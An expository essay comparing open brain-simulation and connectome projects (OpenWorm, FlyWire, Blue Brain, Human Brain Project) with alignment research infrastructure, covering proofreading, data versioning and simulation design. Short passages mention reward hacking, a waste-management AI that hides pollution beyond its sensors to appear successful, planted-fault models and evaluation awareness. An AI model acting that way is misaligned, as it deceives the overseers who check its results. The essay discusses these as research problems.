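# Open biological simulation projects as templates for alignment research infrastructure

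## The simulation projects and the comparison with alignment research

Open biological simulation projects are collaborations that try to simulate an animal's nervous system on a computer, or to supply the maps for doing so, and that publish their data and software for others to use. The best known began in 2011 and tries to simulate a worm one millimetre long. Others have worked on the fruit fly, the mouse and the human brain, with support ranging from volunteer work to hundreds of millions of euros of public money. None has produced a complete working copy of an animal, but several have produced maps, databases and working rules that other scientists now use.

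Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It depends on tests, software and data that many groups share, and somebody has to correct these, keep them running and decide who may change them. The biological projects have done the same work for fifteen years or more, with mixed success, and their record may help the people now building shared infrastructure for alignment.

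### Connectomes, simulations and emulations

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Most of those connections are synapses, the points where one neuron passes a signal to another. Researchers make the map from dead tissue by cutting a brain into very thin slices, photographing them in an electron microscope and following each neuron from one slice to the next.

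A simulation is a computer program that calculates how an organism or a brain behaves over time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more strictly, to distinguish simulation from emulation. In this stricter sense, a simulation matches the real system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the program. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

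The difference matters because matching outputs is easier than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) wired a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, but the researchers call it "biologically meaningless".

Most people in the field say "simulation" for both things, and so do the projects described here. Their ambitions are often closer to emulation.

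### Four projects

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter his new year's resolution to simulate the whole brain of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons (some recent counts give 300). A year later he and Stephen Larson, a doctoral student in San Diego, started OpenWorm with a few others. According to OpenWorm's own history, they soon joined forces with two Russian researchers, one of whom had been building a worm simulation since 2007. They aimed to build a detailed biophysical simulation, in which the worm's behaviour arises from the physics of its cells and muscles. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, counted over 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding. They also reported prototype code in which the connectome moves a simulated body, but acknowledged that it was too coarse for biological research. A harsher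 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk reports no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and attributes this to missing data. The project continues, and in 2024 it updated its simulation stack, the set of programs that together produce the simulated worm.

FlyWire produced a map of the neurons and connections in a fruit fly's brain. The consortium started from images of a single female's brain, which another team had cut into 7,000 slices and scanned. AI software traced the neurons through the images but made many errors, which people then corrected by hand, a job known as proofreading. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that the consortium included more than 76 laboratories and 287 researchers, who together with volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years on it. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published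 the resulting map as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

The Blue Brain Project ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with funding from the Swiss government. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to build a biologically detailed digital mouse brain. His team wrote algorithms that fill each brain region with neurons at realistic densities, grow the neurons' branches and generate the connections between them, rather than tracing every neuron in one animal. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* reports over 18 million lines of code and around 300 peer-reviewed papers, and describes the mission as complete. By that account, the team completed the main set of algorithms for building such a brain, which is different from producing a simulation that behaves like a mouse. An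 independent foundation has offered the tools to other researchers since 2025.

Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the human brain with European Union backing from 2013 to 2023. It was far larger than the others. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports about 500 scientists and €607 million in funding, of which €406 million came from the EU. The Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) reports 155 institutions in 19 countries. A revolt against the project's leadership changed its course early on. It never simulated a whole human brain, but it produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a successor, EBRAINS, an open platform of brain data, software tools and services. EBRAINS now runs through eleven national nodes and a central office. It won another €38 million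 from the EU to fund it through 2026, and it is preparing a permanent legal form.

### Why a wiring map does not settle how neurons behave

With the fly connectome finished, a newcomer might expect a simulated fly to follow quickly. A textbook simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, shows why it does not. The voltage V across the neuron's membrane changes according to

C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + Σⱼ wⱼ · sⱼ(t)

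and the neuron fires when V reaches a threshold θ. Here C is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it stores), g is how fast charge leaks away, and E is the resting voltage. The sum runs over all the neurons j that connect to this one: sⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, and wⱼ is the strength of that connection, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits.

A connectome identifies the neurons in the sum. The number of synapses between two cells roughly indicates the size of w, and FlyWire's researchers used AI to predict its sign from the images. The map does not contain C, g, E or θ, so the fly's 139,255 neurons have four unknown constants each, more than half a million in total. Real neurons are also more complicated than this equation. As Asterisk points out, learning changes both the connection strengths and the neurons' own properties, and a static map cannot capture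 those changes.

Around 2004, a team at Hiroshima University had the worm's wiring but not its connection strengths, so they used machine learning to find values that made a simulated worm back away from a poke on the head. The values they found worked, but other sets would presumably have worked too, and the exercise could not show which set a real worm has.

There is also direct evidence that wiring does not fully predict signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on worm neurons with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often spread differently from what would be predicted from the anatomy, because neurons also signal chemically outside their synapses.

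Still, a wiring map plus crude assumptions can be enough to predict which neurons respond in particular circuits. Philip Shiu, a FlyWire researcher, built a very simplified simulation from the fly connectome and activated its sugar-sensing neurons. The simulation predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, as happens in a real fly. Other researchers have since used it to predict neural activity in grooming and locomotion. Researchers cannot yet predict the behaviour of the whole animal.

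### What alignment researchers share

Specifying a goal for an AI system is hard because people leave so much unstated. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous waste-management system with the goal "reduce pollution". The system might dump the waste in a neighbouring region, beyond the range of its own sensors, and so appear to have succeeded. Researchers have split the general problem into smaller ones that are easier to test, such as avoiding side effects or preventing "reward hacking", where a system collects its reward without doing the intended task.

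An evaluation suite is a collection of such tests for measuring what AI models do. It includes tasks, scoring rules and the code to run them. Interpretability tools let a researcher inspect an AI model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and look for the computations behind an answer. Researchers also share datasets, and some share deliberately misaligned models, which they have trained to have a known fault. Researchers have little reason to trust a fault-detection method on a model with unknown faults if the method misses a planted one.

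Alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because anyone who holds an AI model's parameters knows every connection strength and threshold exactly, and can record all the model's activity without harming anything. AI models are still hard to understand, which suggests that the worm's missing numbers are not the only obstacle to understanding the worm.

### The 2018 proposal

The position paper with the waste-management example already links the two fields. Gopal Sarma, first author on OpenWorm's 2018 overview, wrote it the same year with the psychologist Adam Safron and the AI researcher Nick Hay. The paper makes three claims.

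The first is that simple animals do things that are still difficult for AI systems, and that simulating their nervous systems in virtual environments would let AI researchers use these biological architectures. A worm with 302 neurons can learn and remember. A fruit fly, in Sarma, Safron and Hay's view, navigates as well as the best autonomous vehicles on a tiny fraction of the power. With a well-built simulation, engineers could remove the biological constraints and experiment freely with the design.

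The second claim is that alignment may benefit from neuropsychology and from comparing the brains of different species. They suggest that human values may rest on emotional systems that all mammals share, such as fear, play and care, with specifically human elaborations and several millennia of culture added. An AI system that started out with some of this structure might need fewer examples to learn what people value, and would have fewer chances to do harm while learning. They admit that much of the underlying psychology and biology has reproducibility problems, and propose a community effort to replicate the studies that matter most.

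The third claim is that the two programmes would benefit from being coupled. AI safety researchers had recently built small simulated environments to test whether an artificial agent accepts interruption, avoids side effects and does not tamper with its reward signal. Sarma, Safron and Hay wanted to extend these tests to simulated animals. They likened reward hacking to addiction, and asked whether some species are more prone to it and whether adding a module to a simulated brain could reduce the risk.

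The testing idea needs a simulated animal that senses its surroundings and pursues rewards. In 2018, OpenWorm had signals running from the nervous system to the muscles but none running back, so the simulated worm had no reward to hack. The paper acknowledges that the test suites would be a substantial undertaking. The first claim is dated because most of the progress in AI since then has come from training large neural networks on large amounts of data, without using worm simulations.

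All three are scientific claims about what simulated animals could teach people about AI. Whether alignment researchers should copy the way these projects organise their data, tests and contributors is a separate question. The answer does not depend on the simulations working, because a good procedure for recording who corrected which neuron is useful even if nobody ever simulates the fly.

Parts of the organisational argument exist in the biological literature. Sarma, Lee and colleagues offer OpenWorm's way of combining collaboration tools to other distributed organisations, though not to alignment researchers in particular. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that brain emulation needs not only academic laboratories but also specialised startups and "focused research organizations", which are built for large, coordinated engineering work. Their advice is for people who fund and run brain research.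 A later memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, addresses AI risk but continues the scientific line. It discusses when emulations could arrive relative to superintelligence, and whether they would make the transition safer.

### Where the two fields differ

Any lesson from the biological projects has to survive some large differences.

| | Brain simulation projects | Alignment research |
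|---|---|---|
| Stability of the subject | The worm stays nearly the same for decades | Developers replace AI models within months |
| Ownership | Nobody owns the species | Companies own the strongest AI models and limit access to them |
| Reaction to being tested | A worm does not recognise a test | An AI model may notice a test and change its behaviour |
| Danger of publishing | A wiring map carries little risk | Some data could help people do harm |

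Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. But the wiring data that John White and colleagues published in 1986 were still among OpenWorm's inputs in 2018, and data that stay useful for 32 years are worth a great deal of careful correction. By contrast, a detailed study of one AI model's internals may be out of date before anyone has finished checking it, so the case for shared work is stronger where the tools and methods carry over to the next model.

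Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ease the ownership problem, but outsiders are still mostly studying AI models somewhat weaker than the best ones.

The contrast in testing is a little less sharp than the table suggests, since measurement disturbs animals too. Many recordings of brain activity require fixing the animal's head in place, which prevents much of its natural behaviour. Experimenters can see that constraint and allow for it. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for because the model may give no outward sign of it.

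FlyWire put its entire database online, free to all researchers. Before publishing a set of prompts for getting weapons instructions out of an AI model, or a recipe for training a model to deceive its users, an alignment group has to decide who should be allowed to see it.

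## How shared biological data are collected, corrected and versioned

FlyWire's map is based on images from the neuroscientist Davi Bock and his colleagues, who examined several female fly brains, chose one to image and released the images in 2018. The images' licence allows non-commercial reuse with credit, according to FlyWire's terms of service. Other groups supplied the list of synapses and predicted which chemical each neuron releases. The Princeton team that created FlyWire realigned the images, traced the neurons automatically and built the system people use to correct the tracing.

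This saved much work, but FlyWire also inherited other people's mistakes. Some consortium members noticed that the neurons entering one lopsided structure seemed to be on the wrong side of the brain. The imaging had swapped left and right. For technical reasons the FlyWire team could not flip the images, so they corrected the labels instead. From the front, the fly's left still appears on the viewer's left, as in a mirror.

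### From images to a published map

The 2024 paper by Dorkenwald and colleagues describes a process in which one neural network aligned neighbouring slices and another found the boundaries between cells. Software then grouped what lay inside those boundaries into segments, each a guess at a single neuron. A segment can be wrong because it joins two neurons or contains only part of one.

Proofreaders fix both errors in a web browser. To join two pieces, they mark a place on each. To separate two neurons, they put a few points on either side of the false join, and the program calculates where to cut. They worked mostly on the thick backbones of neurons and added fine twigs only when they came across them or someone wanted them. The professional proofreaders began with every segment in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus. They then took the remaining segments in descending order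 of synapse count, down to 100, and finished with any that had at least one connection of 15 synapses or more.

To measure quality, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen neurons again, without knowing which neurons in their queue were there for that purpose. Their score, F1, combines precision P (how much of the reconstructed neuron really belongs to it) with recall R (how much of the real neuron the reconstruction includes):

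F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the second pass is taken as correct, the average was 99.2% by volume. A high score by volume can still miss many connections, because twigs have little volume but hold most of the sites where a neuron receives signals. The proofread segments contain 93.7% of the sending sides of the detected synapses but only 44.7% of the receiving sides. Raising the latter to 50% would require proofreading over 700,000 more fragments, so the team is waiting for better imaging and software. In its own analyses, the team counts two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which removes many false connections and some true ones.

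A program detected the synapses in FlyWire, and nobody proofread them one by one. The program was trained on 1,965 examples from three tiny cubes of tissue, all in one brain region. It reported about 244 million synapses, of which FlyWire kept about 130 million after removing duplicates, doubtful cases and those that belonged to no segment. The program performs less well on some cell types, particularly sensory neurons.

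Members then identified the neurons, attaching 133,700 labels to 114,209 of them. Anyone could label any neuron, and their name appeared with the label so that others could ask them about it. As a result, a neuron may have several names and no official one. A separate team therefore curated a consistent hierarchy with more than 8,400 cell types.

FlyWire periodically releases a fixed, numbered public snapshot of its data. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed version 630, which has 127,978 neurons. Version 783, used in the 2024 paper, has 139,255. FlyWire still updates the labels in its online browser about once a week, so anyone who relies on them should record the date as well as the version.

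### How many people can edit at once

A single correction can reassign millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and thousands of synapses from one neuron to another. Meanwhile, other people are correcting other neurons, and some are trying to publish results. *CAVE* (Dorkenwald, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that FlyWire uses to handle this.

The system starts from supervoxels, small clumps of voxels that it treats as indivisible. A neuron is a set of supervoxels joined by links, and proofreading means adding or removing links. To make a split, the proofreader marks points on each side, and the system looks for the weakest set of links whose removal would separate the two groups of points.

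The program organizes these links in a tree. It divides the brain into small blocks, groups them into larger blocks, and continues upward until each neuron has a single entry at the top, called its root. An edit changes only the links where it happens and the entries above them, up to the root, so two people can correct different neurons without interfering with each other. At busy times FlyWire has taken in more than 100 edits a minute.

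Each edit produces a new root, and the old one stays on record. Suppose neuron A consists of supervoxels 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B of supervoxels 4 and 5. At 10:02 a proofreader joins 3 to 4. The program creates neuron C, which contains all five, and records that C came from A and B. A synapse inside supervoxel 4 is stored with its position in the brain but without a neuron's name, so a query for the state at 10:00 places it on B, and a query for 10:05 places it on C.

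More generally, let r(s, t) be the neuron to which supervoxel s belongs at time t, and let synapse k run from supervoxel aₖ to supervoxel bₖ. The strength of the connection from neuron X to neuron Y at time t is then

N(X→Y, t) = the number of synapses k for which r(aₖ, t) = X and r(bₖ, t) = Y

Proofreading changes the assignments, r, but not the list of synapses, so a researcher can recover the wiring diagram as it stood at any moment. To keep this fast, the program updates the assignments about once an hour and saves a full copy about once a day. To recover any other moment, it starts from the nearest copy and works through the changes since. A typical query takes about half a second if it matches a saved copy, and about 1.4 seconds if someone has edited the neuron since the copy was saved.

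Without this, maintainers would have to choose between correcting the data and keeping published results reproducible. Anyone who maintains a shared test for AI models has the same problem when they find a wrong answer in the answer key.

The edit history is also useful as data. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, a 2026 study of the zebrafish spinal cord, used it to investigate when further correction stops being worth the money. The researchers replayed the stored merges and splits, saved the map at fixed intervals and recomputed the wiring each time.

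FlyWire has a single, linear history with one current state. *DVID* (2019) describes a database that also allows branches, like those in the version-control system git. A specialist could improve one region in a private branch, publish, and then offer the changes back to the central copy. This would suit laboratories that don't like to show unfinished work, but someone would have to reconcile conflicting branches.

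### What the corrections cost

Version 783 took 3,013,513 edits. From 29,135 timed tasks, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated an average of 79 seconds per edit:

3,013,513 × 79 seconds ≈ 66,100 hours ≈ 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours

They call this a rough estimate. The timings come from early rounds, and they had to adjust them because tasks that needed only a few edits took much longer per edit. The figure covers only proofreading, not imaging or software.

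At first, fly laboratories did much of the proofreading, on the neurons they wanted to study. Later, central teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of what remained, with university staff and workers from two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland. Volunteers from Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons, also helped. More than 200 people made over 100 edits each, but 100 edits take only a little over two hours at 79 seconds each. Professionals proofread most of the segments. The laboratories had little reason to correct neurons that none of them was studying, but a whole-brain map had to include those neurons.

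### Open, selected and closed access

FlyWire's community principles let any member edit anything, and every member sees all corrections immediately. Any fly neurobiology laboratory could apply to join, but members could not share unpublished data with outsiders and needed agreement from the main contributors before publishing it. The *Open Access Policy* of a zebrafish map is looser. It encourages independent researchers to proofread and publish on their own, and the system publicly records every manual edit under the editor's name.

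A stricter design, sometimes called a walled garden, admits only selected members. The community that mapped a female fly's nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, worked roughly this way, under rules set out in *Automated reconstruction proofreading and data ownership guidelines* (Phelps and Mark, 2021). Laboratories submitted a proposal when they joined. Before starting on a neuron, they had to announce the project on a shared Slack channel, and if nobody objected, they had priority to publish the results. Members could not submit a manuscript with the new data until the organisers had posted their own or until 1 January 2022, whichever came first, but the organisers relaxed this rule within months.

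They did not let laboratories lock their neurons against other people's edits, though. They argued that with enough locks nobody could work, and they had no easy way to show which neurons belonged to whose project. They also wanted members to get used to data that keep changing. Locks were unnecessary for stability because a laboratory could note a time and use a "time travel" tool to analyse the data as they stood then.

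In the closed design, paid staff do all the proofreading and outsiders receive the finished product. The Janelia research campus in Virginia used this design for the hemibrain, a 2020 map of about half a fly's brain, and for a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the male map in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the paper on the male map, reports that 29 expert proofreaders worked on it over three years.

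The published figures allow a crude comparison of the labor that open projects and others required. The comparison also includes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, described in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) followed FlyWire's approach and opened their data to the field in July 2023. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

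| Map | Access | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Minutes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | Closed | about 25,000 | 50 | 240 |
| FlyWire (2024) | Open to fly laboratories | 139,255 | 33 | 29 |
| Female brain and nerve cord (2026) | Open | 155,916 | 39 | 30 |
| Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | Closed | about 166,000 | 44 | 32 |

The three recent maps each took about half an hour of labour per neuron. Differences of a minute or two are not meaningful, because the maps are not equally complete and the female brain-and-cord total includes neurons that people have only roughly proofread. The access design seems to have had little effect on the labour. The large drop since the hemibrain probably owes more to better automatic tracing and to decisions about which errors to leave uncorrected. Programs are also starting to make corrections, and have made more than 150,000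 edits in a mouse dataset that runs on the same software as FlyWire.

The better argument for openness is that research can start sooner. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite the Bermuda Principles of 1996, which required the Human Genome Project to release its sequences daily. They argue that a connectome takes years to make, and that holding everything back until the end delays discoveries that the finished parts already make possible. Several groups did publish studies on parts of FlyWire's map while proofreading continued. Outside specialists also catch mistakes, as the swapped images show. But the organisers have to write and enforce rules about who may use whose unfinished work, which a closed team can mostly skip.

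### OpenWorm's data layer

The worm's wiring would fit in a spreadsheet, but the other facts a simulation needs are scattered over decades of papers and several databases, in formats that do not match. Sarma and colleagues describe OpenWorm's solution, a Python package called PyOpenWorm. Contributors collected data from articles and from two reference sites, WormBase and WormAtlas, into one repository. The package stores facts such as "this neuron has this receptor" as a network of statements, and it stores cell shapes and simulation settings in NeuroML, a standard format for describing neurons. Users can query both through the same Python library without knowing how either works.

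The package accepts only data with an original source. Automated tests support this rule, including one that checks that every biological fact has a PubMed identifier, the number of a paper in the main biomedical index. This test takes almost no effort to run, but it cannot detect whether a contributor misread a graph in the paper. The rule was also somewhat flexible, since part of the wiring data came from a "personal communication", though with a public link to the dataset.

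OpenWorm later renamed the package owmeta and included it in a release of the simulation stack. The current tool for wiring data is the C. elegans Connectome Toolbox. According to OpenWorm's project updates, it handles datasets on chemical synapses, electrical connections, signalling outside synapses and measured functional connections. The program that builds the simulated nervous system, c302, can now use any connectome in the Toolbox, so a researcher can run the same simulation on different wiring datasets and see whether the result depends on the choice of dataset.

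### Where the data ran out

OpenWorm's most detailed neurons include ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross a cell's membrane. The standard description, which goes back to the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, gives the current through one type of channel as

I = ḡ · mᵖ · hᑫ · (V − E)

Here V is again the membrane voltage, but E is now the voltage at which this current reverses, and ḡ is the conductance with every channel open. The variables m and h lie between 0 and 1, where m describes how far the channels have opened and h describes how far they remain unblocked. Both change over time at speeds that depend on V. Researchers fit the exponents p and q to the data. Physiologists determine all this by patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass pipette against a cell, hold the voltage at a series of values and record the current.

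OpenWorm's contributors set up a sub-project, ChannelWorm, to gather such recordings. They found recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so for the rest they used data from related channels in other organisms. They digitised curves from published graphs by hand, then used search algorithms to find parameter values that reproduced the curves.

The argument for borrowing values from other animals is that most of the worm's ion channels have close relatives in vertebrates. But related channels can still open at different voltages or speeds, and without a worm recording nobody can tell how far off a borrowed value is. The value will also pass the PubMed test, because it has a valid source, even though that source is about another animal. A useful provenance record therefore needs to include the species and the experimental conditions as well as the paper.

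New recordings arrive slowly. OpenWorm's updates mention a 2019 paper with detailed simulations of two worm neurons. They also mention recordings from a third neuron, which a student converted to an open format in 2021. Fly researchers have a similar shortage of recordings. In their whole-brain simulations, they assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, although in some fly neurons an inhibitory synapse can conduct ten times as much as an excitatory one.

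Sarma and colleagues cite the whole-cell simulation of Karr and colleagues (2012) as evidence that combining many small simulations can produce useful insights. It also gives a good idea of how much work curation takes. The organism, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, is a bacterium with about 525 genes and no nervous system. The simulation is usually quoted as using about 1,900 measured parameters from about 900 papers, or roughly two per paper. If every fly neuron of the same type shared the four constants of the simple equation for a firing neuron, the 8,400 cell types would need 33,600 numbers, which at two per paper means about 17,000 papers. Probably nobody has made the necessary recordings for most of those types.

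Anyone who fits the missing constants by computer can now use the worm signalling measurements that Randi and colleagues published in 2023 to reject combinations that produce the wrong responses. The measurements do not supply the constants directly.

The 2026 fly maps mostly fill gaps in anatomy. Earlier researchers had mapped the brain and the nerve cord in different animals, and could match only a minority of the neurons that run between the two. Bates and colleagues imaged both in one female, so a researcher can follow a pathway from a sense organ through the brain to the neurons that move a leg. By comparing shapes and connections, they also matched 147,846 neurons to cell types named in earlier maps, whereas earlier teams had named most of theirs from scratch. But only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, and a layer of the visual system is missing.

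With the male map, which has 125 million connections, biologists can compare the sexes and begin to see how much individual flies differ. Like the earlier fly map, neither map contains the neurons' electrical properties. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the female map, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that the next step is to test its circuits by experiment. Researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and measured activity in both flies and worms.

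## How the worm simulation is assembled from separate models

OpenWorm turns the worm's wiring data into movement with two main programs, each of which can run without the other. The first, c302, simulates the electrical activity of the neurons and muscles. The second, Sibernetic, simulates the body and the liquid or gel around it.

Much of the public information about how the models fit together comes from a set of design documents. OpenWorm's co-founder Stephen Larson proposed adding them to the project's website in February 2026, in *Integrate Design Documents into docs site*, and credits the AI model Claude as co-author of the changes. OpenWorm has released only the document on body physics so far. The others are drafts awaiting review, and their document numbers have changed, so citing them by title is safer.

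### One run, from wiring to movement

A run takes place in a Docker container, which packages the programs with the system software they need. Inside it, c302 reads a wiring dataset and generates a network of 302 neurons and 95 muscles. Nobody knows how detailed the neurons must be for a simulated worm to behave like a real one, so Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (*c302*, 2018) designed the program to generate the network at several levels of detail. The simplest level uses integrate-and-fire neurons, and the most detailed includes the neurons' branches.

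The recommended level lies in between. According to OpenWorm's draft *Neural Circuit Architecture and Multi-Level Framework* (2026), it treats each neuron as a single sphere whose voltage V follows

C · dV/dt = I_leak + I_slow + I_fast + I_Ca + I_syn + I_gap + I_ext

Here, currents into the cell count as positive. The first four pass through ion channels: a leak channel, a slow and a fast potassium channel, and a calcium channel. I_syn arrives through chemical synapses, I_gap arrives through direct electrical connections, and I_ext is any current the user injects.

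Most worm neurons do not fire. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they pass on. In c302, a variable s between 0 and 1 describes how strongly a synapse is active:

ds/dt = k · σ((V_pre − V_th)/δ) · (1 − s) − s/τ

V_pre is the voltage of the sending neuron, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as V_pre passes the threshold V_th. The constant δ sets the curve's steepness, k sets how fast the synapse activates, and τ sets how slowly it fades. The current into the receiving cell is proportional to s.

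When a motor neuron excites a muscle, the muscle's voltage rises and its calcium channels open. Its calcium concentration then follows

d[Ca]/dt = ρ · I_Ca − [Ca]/τ_Ca

so calcium builds up while the current flows and drains away afterwards. A connecting script converts each muscle's calcium into an activation between 0 and 1 and writes it to a file, which Sibernetic reads.

Sibernetic represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *Body Physics Engine (Sibernetic) Architecture*, give the split as roughly 50,000 for liquid, 40,000 for the elastic body wall and 10,000 for surrounding surfaces. Springs join the elastic particles, and some of these springs belong to muscles. An activation a(t) stiffens them:

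k_muscle(t) = k₀ · (1 + a(t) · m)

where k₀ is the resting stiffness and m sets the muscle's strength. The stiffened springs pull on the body wall, and the body bends. The program then adjusts the pressure until the liquid is almost incompressible, moves every particle and starts again. Each step covers 0.02 milliseconds, so the default run of 15 milliseconds takes 750 steps. At the end the user gets graphs, a video and a file of the worm's changing posture.

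In the forward-crawling circuit that Gleeson and colleagues demonstrated, the user supplies the crawling rhythm by injecting regular pulses of current into two motor neurons and stimulating the head muscles directly. A chain of 18 excitatory and 19 inhibitory motor neurons then carries the wave towards the tail. The circuit shows how a wave can travel but doesn't explain how the worm starts one.

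### What NeuroML standardises

c302 writes its networks in the NeuroML format, which covers neurons' shapes, ion channels and synapses, and which cell connects to which. Underneath it is a more general language, LEMS, for writing out the equations of each component. A NeuroML file can therefore be run by any simulator that supports the format. OpenWorm uses NEURON, a long-established one.

Every quantity in the format has a unit, and a checking program rejects a file that has a voltage where a conductance belongs. OpenWorm's draft rules require contributors to run this check before they submit a change. It catches many mistakes but doesn't test whether a model is biologically accurate. The models of all 302 neurons pass even though they use the same four channels, which OpenWorm's contributors took from a 2008 simulation of worm muscle because they had so few recordings from neurons.

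NeuroML covers the neurons and the electrical side of the muscles, but muscle activation reaches the body simulation through a plain table file with OpenWorm's own layout. OpenWorm's *Integration Map* (2026) rates the link from neuron to muscle as needing little coordination, because both ends use NeuroML and share a codebase, but rates the link from muscle to body as critical. The body simulation breaks if someone changes the file's layout, the number of muscles or the range of activation values.

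### Why the simulated worm cannot feel

In 2018, Sarma and colleagues were developing a reverse step, in which forces on the worm's skin would activate its sensory neurons. In 2026 the Integration Map still lists the script for this step as "to be created". For now, c302 uses extra excitation between neighbouring motor neurons as a stand-in for the worm's sense of its own bending.

Closing the loop requires measuring how far the skin stretches near each touch neuron, converting that stretch into a current and feeding it back to c302. The touch neurons need a channel that opens under strain, so OpenWorm has scheduled this work after the step that gives neurons their own channels.

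A closed loop can also become unstable. If a touch neuron responds too strongly, the worm's movement stretches the skin further, which makes the neuron respond more strongly still. The two programs also advance in steps of different lengths, which can worsen the instability. OpenWorm aims to keep the loop stable for 30 simulated seconds, 2,000 times the length of the current default run.

### What worked and what did not in 2026

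OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* (2026) describes the core simulation as functional, with 83 stabilisation tasks outstanding. The neuron, muscle and body models run together and produce movement. Every chemical synapse has the same strength, 0.09 nanosiemens.

The default run of 15 milliseconds covers at most about one per cent of a worm's crawling cycle. Palyanov and Khayrulin report that real worms crawl at 0.3 to 0.8 cycles per second, so one cycle lasts between 1.25 and 3.3 seconds. At Sibernetic's usual crawling speed, the worm would advance about two thousandths of a millimetre in that time.

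The roadmap nevertheless describes this run as validated to within 15% on measures that include wave frequency. The run covers only one per cent of a wave cycle, which is too little to measure frequency, so the 15% figure presumably rests on longer runs published in 2018, in which the simulated worm crawled at 0.36 to 0.37 cycles per second. The software for repeating the comparison is broken.

Longer runs are possible, but a fault in the plotting and video code uses up the computer's memory on runs of more than two simulated seconds. OpenWorm's draft *Simulation Stack Architecture* reports that a five-second run uses 64 gigabytes. At 0.36 cycles per second, one crawling cycle takes about 2.8 seconds, so making a video of a whole cycle would trigger the fault. It would also be slow. The draft gives a computing time of about ten minutes for 15 simulated milliseconds, and at that rate a full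 cycle would take about 30 hours.

Two other faults make results hard to reproduce. The settings are written into the main script, so changing an experiment means editing the program. The build also fetches the latest code from a named branch of c302 and of Sibernetic, so two people who build the same release a month apart can get different programs.

The last big item on the list, vendor support for OpenCL, is outside OpenWorm's control. The only version of Sibernetic with validated results uses OpenCL, a standard for running calculations on graphics processors from different manufacturers. Apple has dropped OpenCL, and AMD and NVIDIA are prioritizing their own systems. In OpenWorm's container, this version of Sibernetic runs only on the CPU, about ten times slower than necessary.

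The developers are rewriting Sibernetic for Apple's Metal and NVIDIA's CUDA. They first tried Taichi, an intermediate language that could target both, but the elastic forces came out about 287 times too weak. The Metal version uses a different numerical method from the original, and its worm sank until the developers added the upward push of the surrounding liquid as a separate force. This version now reproduces several of the original's demonstrations, while the CUDA version is at an early stage.

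### Why the joins were harder than the parts

In an earlier paper also titled *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) planned to use a web-based platform called Geppetto to pass data from one simulator to the other. Geppetto is now dormant, and a connecting script does part of its job.

OpenWorm's code is spread over 109 repositories, which are separately managed collections of files. Only one brings the parts together. Its main script has five steps, but only the simulation step works. The other four are placeholders for updating the network from the latest data, running tests, analysing the movement and reporting how well it fits.

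Suppose a contributor improves a synapse in c302 and wants to know whether the worm still crawls. They have to edit the build instructions to fetch their own copy of c302, rebuild everything in about 20 minutes, wait ten more minutes for the simulation to run, and then compare pictures by eye. According to the draft, this is why most contributors work on one part in isolation and never see its effect on the whole worm.

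A small change in one part can also break distant parts. The Integration Map gives the example of a contributor who renames the variable `ca_internal` to `calcium_concentration`. The new name is clearer, but four other parts of the planned system read the old one. Somebody has to find all four, get each one updated and merge all the changes at the same time. Five of the nine boundaries on the map need an integration maintainer, and that post is vacant.

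A person who writes a good neural simulator can publish a paper about it, as Gleeson and colleagues did, but gets much less credit for maintaining the table that carries its output to someone else's program. The design documents also neglected these connections at first. An audit found that each had been written in isolation and explained what its part did but not how it connected to the rest.

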